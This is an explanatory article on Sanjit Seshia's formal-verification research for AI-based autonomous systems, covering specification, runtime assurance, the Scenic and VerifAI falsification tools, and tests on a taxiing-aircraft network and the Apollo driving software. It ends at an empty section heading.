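# Sanjit Seshia on formal verification and guaranteed safety for AI systems

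## What it would take to verify an AI system

Sanjit A. Seshia is a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who works on formal methods, which use rigorous mathematics to specify, design and verify systems. He holds the Cadence Founders Chair in electrical engineering and computer sciences, and his honours include the Computer-Aided Verification Award for work on the foundations of SMT solving, according to *Sanjit A. Seshia*, a profile by the professional society IEEE CEDA. SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solving is the automated search for values that satisfy a set of logical and arithmetic constraints. Many verification tools rely on it, and Seshia's doctoral thesis helped pioneer the field, according to his PLDI conference biography, *Sanjit Seshia*.

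Chip designers use formal methods routinely, and programmers use them to find bugs and security holes. Since 2016 Seshia has asked what it would take to apply them to systems that contain AI, such as a car that recognises obstacles with a neural network. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017) calls the goal "Verified AI" and defines it as AI systems with "strong, ideally provable, assurances of correctness" against mathematically specified requirements. His group has built two tools for this, Scenic and VerifAI, and in 2024 he co-signed a proposal, "Towards Guaranteed Safe AI", that extends the demand for such assurances to highly autonomous and general AI.

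### Three inputs and an answer

Formal verification starts from three descriptions. The system model, S, describes the system being verified. The environment model, E, describes everything outside the system that it may interact with, including people. The specification, Φ, is a precise mathematical statement of what the system must or must not do. A verifier is a procedure that takes all three and decides whether S satisfies Φ in E. It may provide a proof if S does, and usually provides a counterexample, which is a run of the system that violates Φ, if S does not.

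For example, at a crossing with two traffic lights, S is the program that switches them, E lets cars arrive from either road at any moment, and Φ requires that the lights never be green together. The verifier checks every combination of states that the program can reach. If none has both lights green, the answer is yes for every possible sequence of arrivals, which watching the crossing could never establish. This answer holds only under the assumptions in E. If a power surge can flip a light and E doesn't include power surges, the crossing is still dangerous even though the proof is valid.

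In the lecture slides *Verified Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, Seshia (2021) divides the field into specification (what the system must do), verification (why it meets the specification or fails to), and synthesis (how to build a system that meets the specification from the start).

### The braking example

*Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components* (Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia, 2017) introduced Seshia's running example, an automatic emergency braking system. A camera captures images of what is ahead, and a neural network, the perception component, classifies whether they contain an obstacle. A controller uses that result, together with speed and distance, to apply the brakes. Braking changes what the camera captures next, so the parts form a closed loop. The requirement is that the car always stay more than 5 metres from the obstacle ahead.

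That sounds like a small problem, and yet each of the three inputs is hard to write down.

The first requirement is E, the model of the system's environment. When engineers verify a device driver, they can let E do anything the hardware interface permits, because that interface is narrow and well defined. A city street at rush hour has no such interface, and nobody can list every relevant variable, let alone every behaviour. Leaving E unconstrained does not help, because if the surrounding cars can swerve without limit, some accident is always possible and the verifier returns many counterexamples that no designer could act on.

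S is hard because of its size. One colour image of 1000 × 600 pixels holds 1.8 million values, each with 256 levels, so there are about 10 to the power 4.3 million possible images, and a camera produces a stream of them. The networks the group used in versions of this example had up to 60 million parameters.

Φ looks easy to write, since "more than 5 metres" is already mathematics, but a specification for the network itself would have to define, in terms of pixel values, which pictures contain a pedestrian. It would have to include a person in a wheelchair and a child half hidden by a parked van, but exclude a person on a billboard. Nobody can write that definition. The difficulty isn't specific to neural networks, since a hand-written program for the same job would lack a specification too.

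From these difficulties Seshia and his co-authors draw five challenges, each with a proposed line of attack.

| Challenge | What AI makes harder | Main answer |
|---|---|---|
| Environment modelling | Designers do not know every agent around the system or how it behaves | Derive assumptions from the system itself and monitor them; learn models of people from data |
| Specification | Perception tasks have no formal definition | Specify the whole system first, then work back to the component |
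| Modelling systems that learn | Networks are huge, and some go on changing in use | Replace the network with a simpler abstraction; describe scenes by meaningful properties instead of pixels |
| Computational engines | Existing tools mostly give yes-or-no answers, while driving mixes continuous motion, chance and degrees of success | Randomised and quantitative methods for generating data and finding counterexamples, as in Scenic and VerifAI |
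| Correct-by-construction design | No established method builds a learned component that meets Φ from the start | Train against a verifier that returns counterexamples; add safeguards in operation |

Solving the first two challenges matters most, because even better engines can't verify anything without a usable E and Φ.

### Specifying the car instead of the classifier

On specification, Seshia and colleagues suggest that "when the problem is too hard, perhaps we should change the problem". For example, a formal definition of "pedestrian" may be unnecessary. The car must not hit anything, and a requirement on its distance from other objects expresses that without mentioning machine learning. Engineers can then work out from this system-level requirement which of the network's mistakes matter.

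Dreossi and colleagues showed how this works in a simulated car that was required not to hit a stationary car up to 60 metres ahead, at starting speeds from 0 to 40 mph. They first assumed that the classifier was perfect and mapped the combinations of speed and distance that still ended in a crash. Then they assumed that it was always wrong and drew the map again. The classifier's answer decides whether the car crashes only where the two maps differ, which they called the region of uncertainty. In this car a radar handled everything within 30 metres, so the region lay entirely beyond that distance.

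They then turned to the real network. They searched over three properties of a scene on a desert road (the other car's sideways position, its distance and the brightness) instead of all possible images. Seshia calls a space of such properties a semantic feature space, as opposed to the space of pixels. They ran the network on pictures from the region of uncertainty and fed its errors back into the full simulation.

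The errors differed greatly in their consequences. The group scored each run with a robustness value, which is positive if the run satisfies the requirement and negative if it breaks it. For a requirement that the gap stay above zero, the value is the smallest gap reached. At 25 mph and 40 metres, a missed car led to a crash, with a value of −24.60. At 28 mph and 50 metres, a misclassification did no harm, and the value was +9.93. A second network failed to recognise a car less than 5 metres away, but this had no effect because the system did not use the camera at that range.

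An accuracy score for the classifier would not have revealed any of this. In a second simulator, the group trained a network to detect cows on the road. It reached 95% accuracy on held-out images, but the car hit the cow in most of the misclassified cases that the group then simulated.

System-level specification therefore avoids the need to define a pedestrian and shows engineers where to look for failures, but it does not yield a proof. Dreossi and colleagues used falsification, a search for counterexamples, and finding none in the scenes searched is not evidence that none exist elsewhere. For models as complicated as theirs, they wrote, "one cannot expect to prove system correctness". They noted that the same division of labour could support a proof if a verifier could give a definite answer for both simplified models and some method could cover the whole region of uncertainty, but they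 left that to future work. Their scenes also had one car and one backdrop, so the difficulty of E remained unresolved.

### Assumptions that a car can check

When nobody can fully describe the environment, one can still ask the narrower question of what would have to be true of it for a particular system to be safe. In *Introspective Environment Modeling*, Seshia (2019) proposed computing these conditions from the system's own sensors and control strategy. He distinguished three degrees of ignorance. Designers may know how the environment works but lack some numbers, such as a friction coefficient. They may know which agents are present but not how they behave. Or they may not even know which agents are present. Standard statistical methods handle missing numbers, and his proposal addresses the two harder cases.

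In his worked example, a self-driving car travels at 20 metres per second in a clear lane, beside a slow line of five cars, A to E, any of which might pull out. The car cannot check the natural requirement, never to touch any object, because it has no complete record of what objects exist. Seshia replaces it with a weaker requirement that, for a short window of time, the car does not collide with any object its sensors currently detect. This substitute is sound only if the sensors detect everything that matters within the window, and he assumes a laser scanner that does so perfectly.

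The car needs 40 metres to stop, so C, D and E are too far ahead to matter. For the other two, Seshia derives limits on sideways speed of 1 metre per second for A and 0.5 for B. The car can measure both speeds, and it re-evaluates them every few milliseconds. As long as A and B stay below their limits, braking is enough to avoid a collision. When either exceeds its limit, the car must switch to a more cautious mode with a weaker guarantee. Seshia's arithmetic is rough, because he allows two seconds for the stop, but steady braking from that speed over 40 metres takes four. Car B would then have longer to drift across, so its limit would have to be lower.

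The general task is to find an assumption Ψ such that the system satisfies "if Ψ then Φ" in every environment its sensors could encounter. Seshia adds that Ψ is useful on the road only if checking it takes little computation, ideally the same time and memory however long the car has been driving. Ψ must also fail well before Φ does, because an alarm at the moment of impact comes too late.

He also described an algorithm for a simplified case, in which a car must keep another car in view on a road divided into squares while a third may cut in. The algorithm treats driving as a game between the controller and the environment. If the controller can always win, no assumption about the environment is needed. If it cannot, the algorithm draws a graph of all the ways the environment can force a failure, and cuts that graph at least T steps before any failure. Each cut link becomes an assumption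 that one particular arrangement of cars will not be followed by another. With T set to one, the method produced three such assumptions, and if any were violated, the system would hand control to the human driver at least one step before a failure. Seshia acknowledged that the graph grows too fast for large problems, that real roads do not always divide sensibly into squares, and that the sensor model was highly simplified.

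Other researchers had identified the same need through different lines of work. Sokolsky, Zhang and colleagues pointed out in *Monitoring Assumptions in Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2016) that verification before deployment cannot rule out errors in use, because nobody can prove assumptions about an environment until that environment is fixed. *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (2021) splits the assumptions behind a proof into separately monitored parts (the starting state, the equations of motion, the sensor errors), since one monitor for the exact and complete set is hard to build. Checking a system's behaviour while it runs is called runtime verification. Bollig, in *Runtime Verification* (2026), presents it as a complement to exhaustive checking that is particularly useful for black-box or partly observable systems.

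### Runtime assurance

With runtime assurance, a system monitors its assumptions during operation and switches to a safe fallback when they fail. The best-known design, Simplex, has been used in avionics and robotics. It uses a verified decision module to switch between an advanced controller that has not been verified and a verified safe controller that performs less well.

*SOTER* (Desai, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018), which Seshia co-wrote, turned this design into a programming framework for robots and tested it on a surveillance drone. The decision module runs at a fixed interval, Δ. While the advanced controller is flying, the module works out every state the drone could reach within 2Δ under any commands. If any of those states is unsafe, the safe controller takes over. The module looks two intervals ahead because the next check may be a full interval away, and the safe controller must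 still have time to act before the drone reaches an unsafe state. Once the drone is back inside a smaller, "safer" region, the advanced controller resumes. Earlier versions of Simplex had no principled way to switch back.

The battery module is the simplest example of the rule. It switches to the landing controller as soon as the current charge, minus the most that any commands could drain in 2Δ, is less than the charge needed to land from maximum height. It gives control back only when the charge exceeds 85%.

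Desai and colleagues proved that a drone built this way never leaves the safe region, provided three things hold:

- Both controllers and the decision module run on schedule, at least once every Δ.
- The safe controller, started anywhere in the safe region, keeps the drone there indefinitely.
- From the safer region, no commands at all can take the drone out of the safe region within 2Δ.

None of these conditions concerns the advanced controller's internal workings, so it can be a neural network of any size as long as its commands come from a known set and it keeps to the timetable. The method's main attraction is that the proof doesn't require verifying this controller, which nobody can do. The second condition is more demanding than it looks, because the safe region has to exclude states where a crash is unavoidable as well as the crash itself. For example, a vehicle one metre from a wall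 at full speed has not yet crashed, but no controller can prevent the crash.

Adding the safe controller reduced performance moderately. On a test course, the drone took 10 seconds with the advanced controller alone, which risked collisions, 24 seconds with the safe controller alone, and 14 seconds with the two combined. In 104 hours of simulated flight, the safe controllers took over and averted a potential failure 109 times, and the advanced controllers were in control more than 96% of the time.

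There were also 34 crashes. In each one, the decision module switched correctly, but the computer did not run the safe controller in time. The authors plausibly expect a real-time operating system, which guarantees such timing, to prevent these crashes. The theorem was correct, but the running software broke its first condition. With nearly one crash for every three rescues, the machine fell far short of what was proved about S, the description of it.

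Two other assumptions matter more for a car. The drone's obstacles were stationary and known in advance, with no wind, and the framework assumed that the drone's estimate of its own position was trustworthy. In the braking example, the estimated distance to the obstacle ahead may be wrong. A decision module that relies on the same faulty camera cannot tell that it should switch, so it needs an independent sensor, as the simulated car had within 30 metres.

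Engineers who cannot derive a monitor can instead train one on simulated failures. Torfah, Junges, Seshia and colleagues did this in *Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy* (2021) for an experimental Boeing network that steers a taxiing aircraft by camera. Their first monitor used only the weather, the time of day and the starting position as inputs, and the aircraft still left the runway at a spot where skid marks covered the centreline. After the group added skid marks as an input, the monitor switched in time from the network to a fallback, which was a simple stand-in for a human pilot, not a verified controller. The group saw "little hope for fully-correct monitors" in such settings, acknowledged that learned monitors lack the hard guarantees of those built from a specification, and described the work so far on introspective environment modelling as very preliminary.

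### From "provably correct" to "ideally provable"

Seshia and his co-authors have revised their founding paper several times, in ways that reflect these difficulties. The July 2016 abstract set the goal of AI systems that are "provably correct" with respect to mathematical requirements. The October 2017 revision kept that abstract, but its opening pages used the softer phrase "strong, ideally provable, assurances". By 2020 the abstract also used the softer phrase. The 2022 revision increased the number of principles for each of the five challenges from one to three.

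The list of challenges also changed. In 2016 the last two were generating training data and scaling up the verification engines. The 2017 revision merged them and made correct-by-construction design the fifth challenge. It conceded that such design may be "difficult, if not impossible" in domains such as driving, and proposed combining checks before deployment with checks in operation as part of the answer. The 2022 version states the reason more bluntly. Many AI systems work in environments that nobody can specify in advance, so there will always be some for which no provable guarantee exists. The group's website, Berkeley Learn Verify, now lists runtime assurance under correct-by-construction design, a much broader use of the term than its original one in chip-making.

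Whether "verified" is the right word depends on what it describes. Seshia and colleagues use "formal verification" broadly, for any technique that draws on formal methods, including simulation that only searches for violations; they mention that some people call this "semi-formal". In the strict sense, which requires a proof, nothing in the braking example is verified. The drone's switching logic is verified, but only on the assumption that obstacles don't move and the software runs on time. The word can describe a goal, or particular parts such as a fallback controller. Calling a whole self-driving car verified would claim more than Seshia's own papers do, unless the assumptions in E were stated too. It would be more exact to say that his methods could deliver a car that engineers have searched hard for failures, with a proven fallback for when its monitors detect that an assumption has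 failed.

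## How Scenic and VerifAI search for failures

To search for counterexamples, Seshia's group uses Scenic to describe the scenes worth trying and VerifAI to choose among them. The braking study varied one car on one desert road, but a busy junction has far more properties to vary, and most combinations of them make useless tests. Fremont, Yue and colleagues point out in *Scenic* (2018) that if a program places twelve cars at random, some will face sideways and others will overlap.

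### A junction in six lines

Scenic is a probabilistic programming language. Its programs contain random choices, so each one describes a probability distribution over scenes instead of a single scene. The program below is adapted, in newer syntax, from one in *VERIFAI* (Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues, 2019). It recreates a March 2017 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which a human driver turning left hit a self-driving car going straight through a junction. Two lanes of stopped traffic had hidden the cars from each other.

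```
ego = new Car on straightLane.centerline
new Car on turnLane.centerline
spot = new OrientedPoint on queueLane.centerline
shift = Range(-0.5, 0.5)
new Car at spot offset by (shift, 0)
new Car at spot offset by (shift, Range(-8, -5))
```

Line 1 puts the self-driving car, which Scenic calls `ego`, at a random point on the centre line of its lane. Line 1 gives no direction, so the car faces the way the lane runs. Line 2 does the same for the car that will turn left. Line 3 picks a random point in the queue of stopped traffic, and line 4 picks a random number between −0.5 and 0.5. Line 5 places a car at that point, shifted sideways by that many metres, and line 6 places another one 5 to 8 metres behind it. Both queued cars have the same sideways shift because line 4 draws the number only once.

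By default, Scenic makes objects stay inside the mapped area and prevents them from intersecting, so these lines don't need to forbid overlapping cars. Users can add their own hard constraints with `require`. They can also write `require[0.9]`, which ensures that a condition holds in at least 90% of scenes.

Scenic enforces the rules by randomly sampling whole scenes until one satisfies them all. This gives exactly the distribution that the program describes, but it can be slow, and it never ends if no scene satisfies the rules. To reduce the number of rejected scenes, Scenic rules out some impossible positions in advance, such as points so close to the edge of the road that a car centred there would extend past it. In Fremont and colleagues' experiments, reasonable scenarios needed at most several hundred samples, which took a few seconds.

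A simulator then runs the finished scene. For the Tempe crash, one controller steered the turning car along an ideal path computed from map data. Another kept the self-driving car at a constant speed, or braked when a simulated "smart intersection" warned of the turning car. By repeating this from many starting positions, the group could work out how early the warning had to come, but their paper doesn't give the figure.

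### How random a test should be

A good set of tests needs variety as well as rules. A generator that kept producing the same legal scene would obey every rule but find almost no failures. Fremont, Donzé and Seshia (2017), in *Control Improvisation*, turned this concern into a mathematical problem. They started from computer-generated jazz, where a program should follow the rules of harmony, stay recognisably close to a melody, and vary its solos. People who test software with random inputs want much the same things.

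Let I be the set of all sequences, within given length limits, that obey the hard rules. Let A be the part of I that also has some desired but optional property, such as similarity to a reference. A program that draws a sequence w from a distribution D solves the control improvisation problem if D meets three conditions:

- Hard constraint: Pr[w ∈ I] = 1.
- Soft constraint: Pr[w ∈ A] ≥ 1 − ε, where ε is the tolerated share of exceptions.
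- Randomness: λ ≤ D(w) ≤ ρ for every w in I.

A lower bound λ above zero means every permitted test can occur, and an upper bound ρ below one limits how often any single test occurs.

The conditions can conflict. Suppose the program must produce three-digit variations on 001 without two 1s in a row. Five strings qualify: 000, 001, 010, 100 and 101. Only 000, 001 and 101 have the soft property of differing from 001 in at most one digit. If ε is 0 and ρ is 1/4, no solution exists, because three strings with a probability of at most 1/4 each cannot add up to 1. Raising ρ to 1/3 solves the problem, and so does raising ε to 1/4, which allows 100 as a fourth string.

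Berkeley Learn Verify describes this theory as the basis of Scenic's back end. The 2018 paper says only that scene generation is "closely related" to control improvisation, with the program itself specifying the randomness in more detail than two bounds could.

### What later versions can describe

The first version of Scenic described only where things are at the start. An extended paper, *Scenic* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020), added behaviours, which are small programs that choose an agent's actions at every time step. A behaviour can react to the simulation as it runs. For example, a car can follow its lane until it comes within 5 metres of an object, brake, and then resume following the lane. Users can also require a condition to hold throughout a run or at some point during it, and Scenic discards runs that break the requirement.

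Until 2023 Scenic was essentially two-dimensional and treated every object as a box. It would reject a robot vacuum under a table as a collision, and it ignored anything that blocked the view. Vin, Kashiwa and colleagues (2023), in *3D Environment Modeling for Falsification and Beyond with Scenic 3.0*, added exact shapes, lines of sight that stop at obstacles, and requirements in full linear temporal logic. One line now asks for scenes in which a crossing car stays hidden until it is less than 75 metres away:

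```
require (not ego can see car) until distance to car < 75
```

This matters for perception because the older version would have labelled a car behind a building as visible. In earlier projects, people had to remove such images from the training data by hand.

### Round the loop

VerifAI takes the three inputs of formal verification in executable form: a system that can run in a simulator, an environment model (usually written in Scenic), and a requirement. In each cycle of the search, a sampler picks a point in the semantic feature space, the simulator runs the corresponding scene, and a monitor scores the run against the requirement. VerifAI records any counterexample in an error table. It treats the simulator as a black box, so it can work with most simulators used in industry but cannot reason about what happens inside them.

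The feature space can be small. VerifAI's *Basic Usage* page defines one for a road blocked by a broken-down car and traffic cones. Its features include the car's colour and rotation, small shifts in the cones' positions, and which cones have fallen over.

The monitor computes the robustness value. For "always stay more than 5 metres away", the margin at each moment is the distance minus 5, and the value for the run is the smallest margin. If a run has distances of 9, 7 and 6 metres, the margins are 4, 2 and 1, so its value is +1. If the distances are 8, 5.5 and 4.2 metres, the margins are 3, 0.5 and −0.8, so the value is −0.8. The negative value makes this run a counterexample, even though the car kept its distance most of the time.

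For "eventually", the monitor takes the largest margin instead. Vin and colleagues required a robot vacuum to clean more than a third of a room within five minutes, so a run that cleaned only 30% would score about −0.03. With 16 toys on the floor, 11 of 25 runs failed.

### Choosing the next scene

Passive samplers ignore these scores. The simplest one draws points at random, which tends to produce clusters and gaps. A Halton sequence avoids these by placing points according to a fixed rule. For the first feature, each counting number is written in binary, and its digits are reversed and put after the point. The numbers 1, 2, 3 and 4 are 1, 10, 11 and 100 in binary, so they become 0.1, 0.01, 0.11 and 0.001, which are 1/2, 1/4, 3/4 and 1/8 of the way along the range. Later points keep filling the gaps. Each further feature uses a different prime number as its base.

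Active samplers use the scores to choose the next values to test. Suppose the car started at 8 metres per second in the first run above and 12 in the second. A cross-entropy sampler might divide the range from 5 to 15 into five equal buckets, each with a 20% chance of supplying the next speed. According to Scenic's source code, a positive score leaves the sampler's distribution unchanged, so the first run has no effect. The second run's score of −0.8 raises the probability of the bucket from 11 to 13. If each update kept 90% of the old distribution and gave the rest to that bucket, its chance would rise to 28% and the others would fall to 18% each. After ten counterexamples from the same bucket, its chance would be 72%.

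Bayesian optimisation can also learn from passing runs. It keeps a statistical estimate of the score across the feature space and updates it after each run, so a run that passes by 1 metre looks more promising than one that passes by 4. VerifAI's *Search Techniques* page also lists simulated annealing as active, though the 2019 paper called it passive.

Cross-entropy sampling may keep finding versions of one failure and neglect the rest of the space. Viswanadha, Kim and colleagues addressed this in *Parallel and Multi-Objective Falsification with Scenic and VerifAI* (2021) with a "multi-armed bandit" sampler, named after the problem of choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts. It rates each bucket by the share of its runs that were counterexamples, plus a bonus of √(2 ln t / n), where t is the number of runs so far and n is the number in that bucket. After 100 runs, a bucket with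 20 counterexamples in 50 tries would rate 0.40 + 0.43 = 0.83. A bucket with none in 5 tries would rate 1.36, so the sampler would try it next.

They compared the samplers on seven driving scenarios, requiring the centres of the cars to stay at least 5 metres apart. The bandit sampler found slightly fewer counterexamples than cross-entropy sampling, but they were more widely spread. It did much better on a harder task, which was to find a single run in which the car came too close to five other cars. Cross-entropy sampling found no such run when runs were scored only on all five violations together. The bandit sampler could build on runs that violated some of the requirements, and it found a run that violated all five when the requirements had a priority order and five simulations ran in parallel.

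### Testing the network only where it matters

Even a good sampler needs a full simulation for every point, which can take a minute or more. Compositional falsification, the method behind the braking study, reduces the number of simulations by testing the neural network separately. The network needs testing only on pictures from the region of uncertainty, where its output determines whether the car crashes.

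Running a classifier on a picture takes much less computation than simulating a drive. Dreossi and colleagues tested two networks on 1,000 pictures each and interpolated between the results to map where each network missed the car. The maps were wrong on about 9% and 17% of 300 new pictures, which was accurate enough to suggest candidates for full simulation. One network, AlexNet, tended to miss cars in the middle of the road. At 27 mph and 45 metres, a car there led to a crash with a robustness value of −23.86. When the car was moved to one side at the same speed and distance, the network detected it and the value was +9.09.

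If the network's mistakes are harmless in the full simulation, the method revises the region and tries again until it finds a counterexample or runs out of time. An interpolated map can miss isolated errors. The group found one by sampling, a missed car surrounded by correct answers, and there may have been others between the sampled points.

### The 2019 demonstrations

The *VERIFAI* paper tested a car that had to steer around the broken-down vehicle and cones. A neural network estimated the distance to the cones, and the car began to change lanes when the estimate fell below 15 metres. The falsifier varied the positions of all objects, the colour of the broken-down vehicle, and the car's speed and reaction time. It found that the network missed the cones when the vehicle behind them was orange, so the car changed lanes too late and crashed.

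Few people would think to test for this failure, but the designers still had to make colour one of the features. The documentation's version of the scenario allows only a limited range of colours centred on an orange-brown. If the experiment used the same range, the designers had already directed the search towards the failure.

Dreossi and colleagues also tested a neural network that balances a pole on a moving cart, a standard exercise in reinforcement learning. They varied the cart's starting position and rotation and the pole's mass and length, and the controller failed in 38 of 1,000 runs. That count is not a reliable estimate of how often the controller fails. According to the paper's text, the controller's reward function guided the sampling, but according to the figure caption, the sampling was random. Guided sampling would inflate the number of failures. Even with random sampling,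 the 3.8% rate would apply only to the ranges the group chose.

### Retraining on the failures

Counterexamples can also serve as training data. The simulator places every object, so it can label each image correctly without human help. Fremont and colleagues tried this with squeezeDet, a network that detects cars, on images from the video game Grand Theft Auto V. The network did poorly when one car partly hid another. They wrote a short Scenic program to generate such scenes and replaced 5% of the 5,000 training images with the results. Precision, the share of reported cars that were real and correctly located, rose from 62.8% to 68.9% on overlapping cars and stayed about the same on the original test images. The results varied a good deal between the eight training runs, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

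They also started from a single mistake, an image in which a network detected three cars instead of one. By changing one aspect of the scene at a time, they traced the problem to the car's model, viewing angle and closeness to the camera. Replacing 10% of the training set with varied images of close cars raised precision on a general test set from 82.9% to 87.4%, while recall, the share of real cars found, fell from 92.7% to 91.6%. Using cropped, flipped and blurred copies of the original image instead reduced precision to 78.7%, probably because the network overfitted to that one image.

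Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues (2018), in *Counterexample-Guided Data Augmentation*, turned the process into a loop that finds images the network gets wrong, adds some to the training set, retrains the network, and searches again. Their network had a precision of 98% on ordinary test images but only 62% on counterexamples found by random sampling. Retraining this way raised average precision across several sets of counterexamples by 14 to 16 percentage points, while conventional image changes raised it by 5. All the images were synthetic, with cars pasted onto 35 road backgrounds, so the gains may not carry over to images from real cameras.

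The error table helped direct the search. When the group limited sampling to the backgrounds, car models and other features the table had flagged, they found 329 errors in 10,000 tries, compared with 103 for random sampling and 287 for Halton sampling. They also used the table to explain failures, which is riskier. For example, they suggested that the network misses white cars driving away on forest roads, but this pattern appeared in only 13 of 500 counterexamples. Without knowing how often it appeared among correctly classified images, nobody can tell whether it made errors more likely.

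The first search for new errors took about 6 hours, the second 14 and the third 26, and the group stopped the fourth after more than 50. They called this growing effort "an informal, empirical measure of increasing assurance". Search time measures how rare the errors had become for that search method, not how serious they were. On the errors from the third search, the twice-retrained network still had a precision of only 53%.

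## What the tools found in aircraft and cars

The experiments described so far used networks and scenes that Seshia's group had picked. In 2020 the group tried Scenic and VerifAI on two systems that others had built: Boeing's experimental taxiing network and a real car running Apollo, Baidu's open-source self-driving software.

### The aircraft and its shadow

Boeing's system, TaxiNet, has a forward-facing camera on the right wing. A neural network uses each image to estimate the aircraft's distance from the runway's centreline and the angle between its heading and the centreline. A hand-written controller uses these two estimates to steer. Boeing required the aircraft to stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline.

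Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, tested this in the X-Plane flight simulator. Their Scenic program varied the aircraft's starting position and angle, the time of day between 6 am and 6 pm, the type of cloud and the amount of rain. Because a run could start up to 8 metres off the line, they relaxed the requirement to give the aircraft ten seconds to get within 1.5 metres of it, after which it had to stay there until the 30-second run ended. Boeing did not tell the Berkeley researchers which images it had used for training, so they could not target known gaps in the training data.

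In more than 4,000 random runs, the aircraft met the requirement only 55.2% of the time, and it left the runway altogether in 9.1%. (These figures come from a copy that the Berkeley team trained after Boeing shared the training details. Boeing's own version behaved similarly.)

Plotting the scores against each condition exposed several weaknesses. The aircraft did badly in the early morning, when the light was dim. It also veered off the runway about 1,400 metres along, where a second runway crosses the first and hides its centreline and edge markings. Dark cloud worsened the aircraft's performance at 8 am but improved it at 2 pm, which was harder to explain.

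The researchers compared images from different times and noticed that the aircraft's own shadow enters the picture shortly after noon and moves across it during the afternoon. Cloud makes the shadow much fainter. To test whether the shadow caused the afternoon swings in performance, they ran cloudless scenes that differed only in the time of day, once with shadows and once with shadows switched off in the simulator. The swings disappeared without shadows. They also repeated the failed runs using the true position and angle instead of the network's estimates. The aircraft passed every time, so the fault was in the network, not the controller.

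This is a better diagnosis than the group's earlier guess about white cars on forest roads, because this time they changed the suspected cause and watched the effect. The diagnosis still depended on which conditions they chose to vary. They had included a tyre mark on the runway but dropped it when it seemed to make almost no difference, yet skid marks did matter in the 2021 monitor study.

The researchers then trained new versions of the network, using as many images as before.

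| Training images | Met the requirement | Left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original set | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| Random scenes from the Scenic program | 82% | 3.9% |
| The same program, with evenly spread (Halton) sampling | 83% | 0.6% |
| More scenes near the crossing and the start of the runway | 86% | 0.5% |

The last version rarely left the runway at the crossing, but it typically still strayed several metres there and did worse than the other two new versions along the rest of the runway. Adding failures to an existing training set worked less well. For the network with an 82% pass rate, adding 20% more ordinary images raised the rate to 85%. Adding the same number of images from a learned distribution of failures left it at 82%, and adding images of the crossing alone lowered it to 73%. Retraining on counterexamples had clearly helped in the group's earlier work on detecting cars, so the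 method's value seems to depend on the task.

Fremont and colleagues called a 14% failure rate "clearly not good enough for a safety-critical system" and noted that TaxiNet was a simple prototype that nobody meant to deploy. The percentages also depend on the Scenic program, which started some runs with the plane 8 metres off the line and pointing 30 degrees away from it, so ordinary taxiing would presumably produce fewer failures. Since the same program supplied the new training images and the test runs, the improvement may not carry over to another airport.

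### From the simulator to a test track

To find out how often failures in simulation also happen with a real car, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, repeated simulated cases at GoMentum Station, a test facility in Concord, California. They first built a detailed digital copy of part of the site for the simulator. In their scenario, the car turns right at a junction while a pedestrian starts to cross, hesitates, and walks on. The tests varied how long the pedestrian waited before starting, how far the pedestrian walked before hesitating, and how long the hesitation lasted. The centres of the car and the pedestrian had to stay more than 2.5 metres apart. The car's front bumper is 2.1 metres from its centre, so this leaves little room in front.

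About 2% of 1,294 simulated cases broke the requirement. The group used plots of the results to choose seven cases for the track. Two had failed in simulation, three had passed but lay close to failures, and two had passed with only safe cases around them. The researchers avoided another set of failures, in which the pedestrian waited a long time before setting off, because the track equipment could not easily reproduce them.

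On the track, a motor pulled a pedestrian dummy across the road on a platform. The group ran each case several times, for 23 runs in all. Of the eight runs of the two cases that had failed in simulation, five were unsafe (62.5%). In one unsafe run, the car braked, crept forward repeatedly while the dummy hesitated, and hit it. Of the 15 runs of the other five cases, 14 were safe (93.3%).

These figures are encouraging but very rough. Even if all the runs were independent, a 95% confidence interval would run from about 24% to 91% for the first and from about 68% to almost 100% for the second. The runs repeated seven cases at one junction, so they carry less information than independent runs would. The closest approach also varied widely. In one case it was 5.85 metres in simulation and 1.94 metres in the first run on the track. In another it ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 metres over five runs.

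Some of the mismatch came from the equipment. The platform could not start automatically when the car began moving, so someone started a countdown and triggered the dummy by hand. GPS errors could shift the car's starting point, the simulated laser scanner returned fewer points than the real one, and Apollo ran on different computers in the car and in the laboratory.

The group simulated the pedestrian's actual movements from four track runs, five times each, to separate the simulator's errors from timing errors. The paths looked similar, but the simulated car turned more sharply, possibly because the simulator did not properly model a slight uphill slope. The group measured the difference with the Skorokhod metric, which gives the largest deviation between two timed paths. Two paths that differ by 1 metre at one point, or by a constant delay of 1 second, are 1 apart. The simulated and real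 paths were 5 to 11 apart on this scale. Repeated simulations of the same case were 1 to 4 apart, which shows that Apollo, or its connection to the simulator, did not behave identically each time.

If this metric had a small enough bound, a guarantee about the simulated car would also hold for the real one. For example, a car that keeps its distance with 6 metres to spare in simulation would still be safe if its real path never deviated from the simulated one by more than 5 metres. But none of the seven cases had more than 3.5 metres to spare. Fremont and colleagues concluded that their simulator was not yet accurate enough to support guarantees about the real car.

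They also replayed Apollo's logs to find the cause of each of the six unsafe runs. Before the collision, Apollo had failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second. In another run, it wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. In the other four, it detected the pedestrian but kept switching between giving way and going first, so a test of the perception network alone would have missed those failures.

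Track tests are slow, since setting up took eight people half a day and about 25 runs took another half day. *Querying Labeled Time Series Data with Scenario Programs* (Kim, Shanker and colleagues, 2025) proposed searching existing recordings instead. Its algorithm takes a Scenic program that describes a simulated failure and finds real footage in which the labelled positions and manoeuvres match it. Engineers can then run the perception network on that footage to see whether it fails there too.

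The algorithm gave the right answer for 80% of 20 short videos from Boston, compared with 60% for GPT-4o and 45% for Claude 3.5, two models from 2024. Its mistakes came from wrong labels, such as a car marked as switching from a left turn to a right turn. The search slows sharply as objects are added, because it may have to try every way of pairing the objects in the program with those in the video. With eight objects there can be 40,320 pairings, and the search hit its ten-second limit. Kim and colleagues tested only the search and did not check whether any simulated failure recurred in the footage. Recordings are also limited because the traffic in them cannot react to what the tested car would have done.

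### Nineteen rules in order of priority

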